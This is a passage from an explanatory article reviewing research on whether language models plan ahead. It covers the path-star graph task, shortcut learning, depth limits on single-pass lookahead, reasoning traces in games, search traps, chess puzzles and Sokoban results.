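Suppose the network could learn any of ten operations at each of the three stages. Only one of the 1,000 possible combinations would help. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the length of the path. The network can instead memorise the first step of each training graph, but this doesn't help it on new graphs.

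"The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction" calls the copying rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues. To test for it, the researchers put a randomly chosen first node into the answer and let the network continue. The network followed that node's arm to the end almost every time, even when the arm didn't lead to the goal. More data wouldn't remove the problem, because the copying rule works on any number of examples.

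### Changing the order or the training signal

If the network has to write the path backwards, as 43, 71, 5, 80, 7, every step is easy because only one arrow leads into each node. By the time it writes 80, the later steps are already in its input, so the reversed path is a simple form of written lookahead. Even networks trained from scratch learned this version.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also kept the original order but replaced the revealed part of the answer with meaningless tokens, so the networks had nothing to copy. The networks then could not learn most graphs even in training, but on some easier graphs they succeeded on new examples too. On the five-arm graph, GPT-2 large learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as we would expect if it was learning to work backwards.

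Later work found other training methods that succeed. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) added a second training task, where the network predicts the order of later tokens. Of the methods compared on the five-arm graph, only this one reached perfect accuracy. Networks failed when trained to predict several future tokens at once.

*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) tested diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill it in out of order. Three of the four were almost perfect on the five-arm task, while an ordinary language model stayed at about 20%. However, the diffusion models' training was unstable, and they learned reliably only from examples where the later nodes were filled in first. The ordinary model's failure is therefore due to left-to-right training and is little evidence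 that the task is hard.

### How far ahead a single pass can look

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found in *The Depth Ceiling* that even ordinary training can succeed when the arms are short. They trained each model on arms of a single length and asked it for only the first node, with no written reasoning. They define depth as the number of nodes on each arm after the start, so the example above has a depth of 4.

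| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth at which it beat guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Further training on the task | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | A few examples in the prompt | 7 |

This partly contradicts the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, but their five-arm graph is one step deeper than the small transformer could manage. The scoring is also lenient, because a model passes a depth if it does detectably better than chance with at least one of the five numbers of arms tested, so GPT-5.4 may not solve seven-step graphs reliably.

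The models in this experiment had no later nodes to copy and still failed on longer arms, so the Clever Hans cheat can't be the whole explanation. Training on only the first step is enough to cause the failure. Predicting the later nodes helps only if the network can't get them by copying.

The limit depends more on which solutions training finds than on what a network can compute. Xu and colleagues' models never beat guessing when trained on depths of 6, 7 or 8, but some models trained at depth 5 beat guessing at those greater depths. In earlier work they cite, small transformers trained on a mix of short and long problems handled at least 15 steps almost perfectly.

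In 95% of its errors, the trained Qwen 2.5-7B named a node on the correct arm but too far from the start. A model would make this mistake if it followed the arrows back from the goal and stopped too early, but not if it guessed among the first nodes.

Xu and colleagues also found that the small transformer's attention concentrated on the right path when it solved graphs with three or more arms. They take this as a sign that the transformer works backwards from the goal. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found information about later nodes in a network's activations before the network wrote its answer. Neither study changed the activations to see whether the first step would change, so the evidence is only correlational and weaker than the patching results for Leela.

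### When the model writes its lookahead down

Written reasoning makes the task much easier because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the network can follow one arrow at a time. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path back from the goal before answering. After only 20 training updates, the models solved graphs of depth 20, the deepest tried.

On the star graph, the written steps lead directly to the answer, but in a game a model can write out a long line of moves and then choose its move for other reasons. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this using four-in-a-row, where players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4×9 board. They collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and used GPT-5 to turn each into a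 tree of the moves it mentioned.

They then tried to predict the chosen move from the tree. Their heuristic $h$ counts features such as two or three pieces in a row. For positions where the opponent moves next, one version of their model computes

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the replies the language model wrote down. On the language model's own turns, the minimum becomes a maximum. Suppose a move has a rating of 3 at first and −5 after the opponent's best reply. With $\gamma = 1$ it counts as −5, with $\gamma = 0$ as 3, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ as −1.

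The best-fitting $\gamma$ was close to zero for every language model. A greedy rule that ignored everything after the first move predicted the models' choices better than minimax over the full tree. The greedy rule alone predicted the choice correctly in 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for minimax alone.

The greedy rule scores the board after the language model has moved, when the opponent is about to play, and gives the opponent's threats their own weight. A move that leaves the opponent three in a row with an open end therefore scores lower, even though the winning reply comes one move later. A good heuristic can include some of the results of lookahead in this way, as the Sokoban deadlock tables do.

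Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models and let each model choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced these figures to 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lines of play as well made almost no further difference.

The text therefore affects the choice, but the deeper lines seem unnecessary once the shallow paragraphs are there. The deeper lines could still have influenced what the model wrote after them. If a model works out a deep line and then writes that the first move is strong, deleting the line leaves that conclusion in the text. A better test would remove the deep line and have the model rewrite everything after it.

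The results are also averages over ordinary turns, and in many of these the deeper lines may support the move that already looked best. Repeating the edits only in positions where the greedy move loses would show whether the models use deeper lines when the right move depends on them.

### First steps that look good and fail

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds such cases from questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts that a program explores link by link. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. The link "filming location" may look relevant because it leads to a place, but the right path starts with "director".

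In the study, a trap was a first step that ranked among the best by its immediate score but led somewhere much worse than another available step did. For example, it might lead to a region from which the answer couldn't be reached. Every question also had a first step that wasn't a trap and could lead to the answer. The table compares four ways of choosing steps.

| Method | Chose a trap first | Reached the answer after a first error |
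|---|---|---|
| Highest immediate score | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search, keeping eight partial paths | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead of two steps | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE, the researchers' own method | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Beam search keeps several paths open, but it ranks them by their accumulated immediate scores, so a good path with a poor start can still drop out. FLARE samples paths up to three steps long and has a language model judge each one as a whole. All the strategies the researchers compared did about equally well when forced to take the right first step, and all failed when forced to start with a trap.

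These results show that external lookahead helps a language model avoid traps, but not that the model can't look ahead in its own reasoning. The traps come from steps with high immediate scores, and the first method always takes the step with the highest one, so its failures largely follow from the setup. Wang and colleagues define step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy and conclude that it can't amount to planning.

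Newer models make that conclusion hard to accept in general. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks based on a planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. Gemini did worse when meaningless names replaced the meaningful ones in the tasks, but it remained competitive. The paper doesn't report how often the attractive first step was wrong, so the number of tasks solved doesn't measure how well the model avoids such steps.

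Chess puzzles allow a rough comparison between problems where greedy heuristics often fail and problems where they usually work. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports results by puzzle theme. The themes include "attraction", where the player lures an enemy piece to a bad square, often with a sacrifice, and "hanging piece", where the player can take an undefended piece.

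| Model | Attraction | Hanging piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 80% |
| GPT-5-chat | 40% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 8% |

Greedy choice doesn't seem to be the main problem, because attraction puzzles would then be much harder for every model. The two strongest models do slightly worse on them, but the other two do slightly better. All the scores are multiples of four, which suggests 25 puzzles per theme, so the gap for GPT-5 may be a single puzzle. GPT-5 also beats GPT-5-chat, a version meant for quick replies, by an even wider margin on hanging pieces than on attraction. GPT-5's advantage seems to extend to chess in general, not just to sacrifices.

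### Sokoban compared with a maze

In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 225 Sokoban levels with one to three boxes, and on mazes with the same graphics but no boxes. Unlike a push in Sokoban, a step in a maze can always be undone. The models either wrote the whole solution at once or made up to three moves before receiving the updated board. The table gives the share the models solved when given a text description of the board.

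| Model | Sokoban, all at once | Sokoban, in turns | Maze, all at once | Maze, in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 66.2% | 85.3% | 82.2% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 84.0% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 8.9% | 32.4% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The two Qwen models have the same architecture, but only the Thinking version writes long reasoning before it answers. It is also better at predicting the result of a single move, which lookahead requires. When Zhang and colleagues tested this, the Thinking model was right 81% of the time and the Instruct model 22%, which is close to chance.

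GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash predict single moves almost perfectly, so their failures must come later. Across text and image inputs, they failed 140 Sokoban attempts when playing in turns, and 131 of those ended in a deadlock. They were allowed three times as many moves as the reference solution needed, so they rarely ran out. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the pushes that caused these deadlocks moved a box closer to a target, so it is unclear how many were greedy errors.

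The mazes aren't a perfect match either, because they differ from Sokoban in more than whether moves can be undone. Reversible moves don't by themselves make a puzzle easy. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), no model solved any of the sliding puzzles in one test, even though the researchers offered only valid moves. GPT-5-Thinking failed mostly by returning to earlier positions.

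Zhang and colleagues also trained the Thinking model on solutions to 8,000 Sokoban levels. When it played in turns from text, its success rate fell from 32.4% to 18.7%, and the number of attempts that ended in a deadlock rose from 135 to 159. During training, it became steadily better at predicting the text of solutions to other levels but solved fewer of those levels. The path-star networks had the same problem, since they learned to continue a correct path but not to start one. But the trained model made more moves per turn before it received the new board, which could also explain the extra deadlocks.
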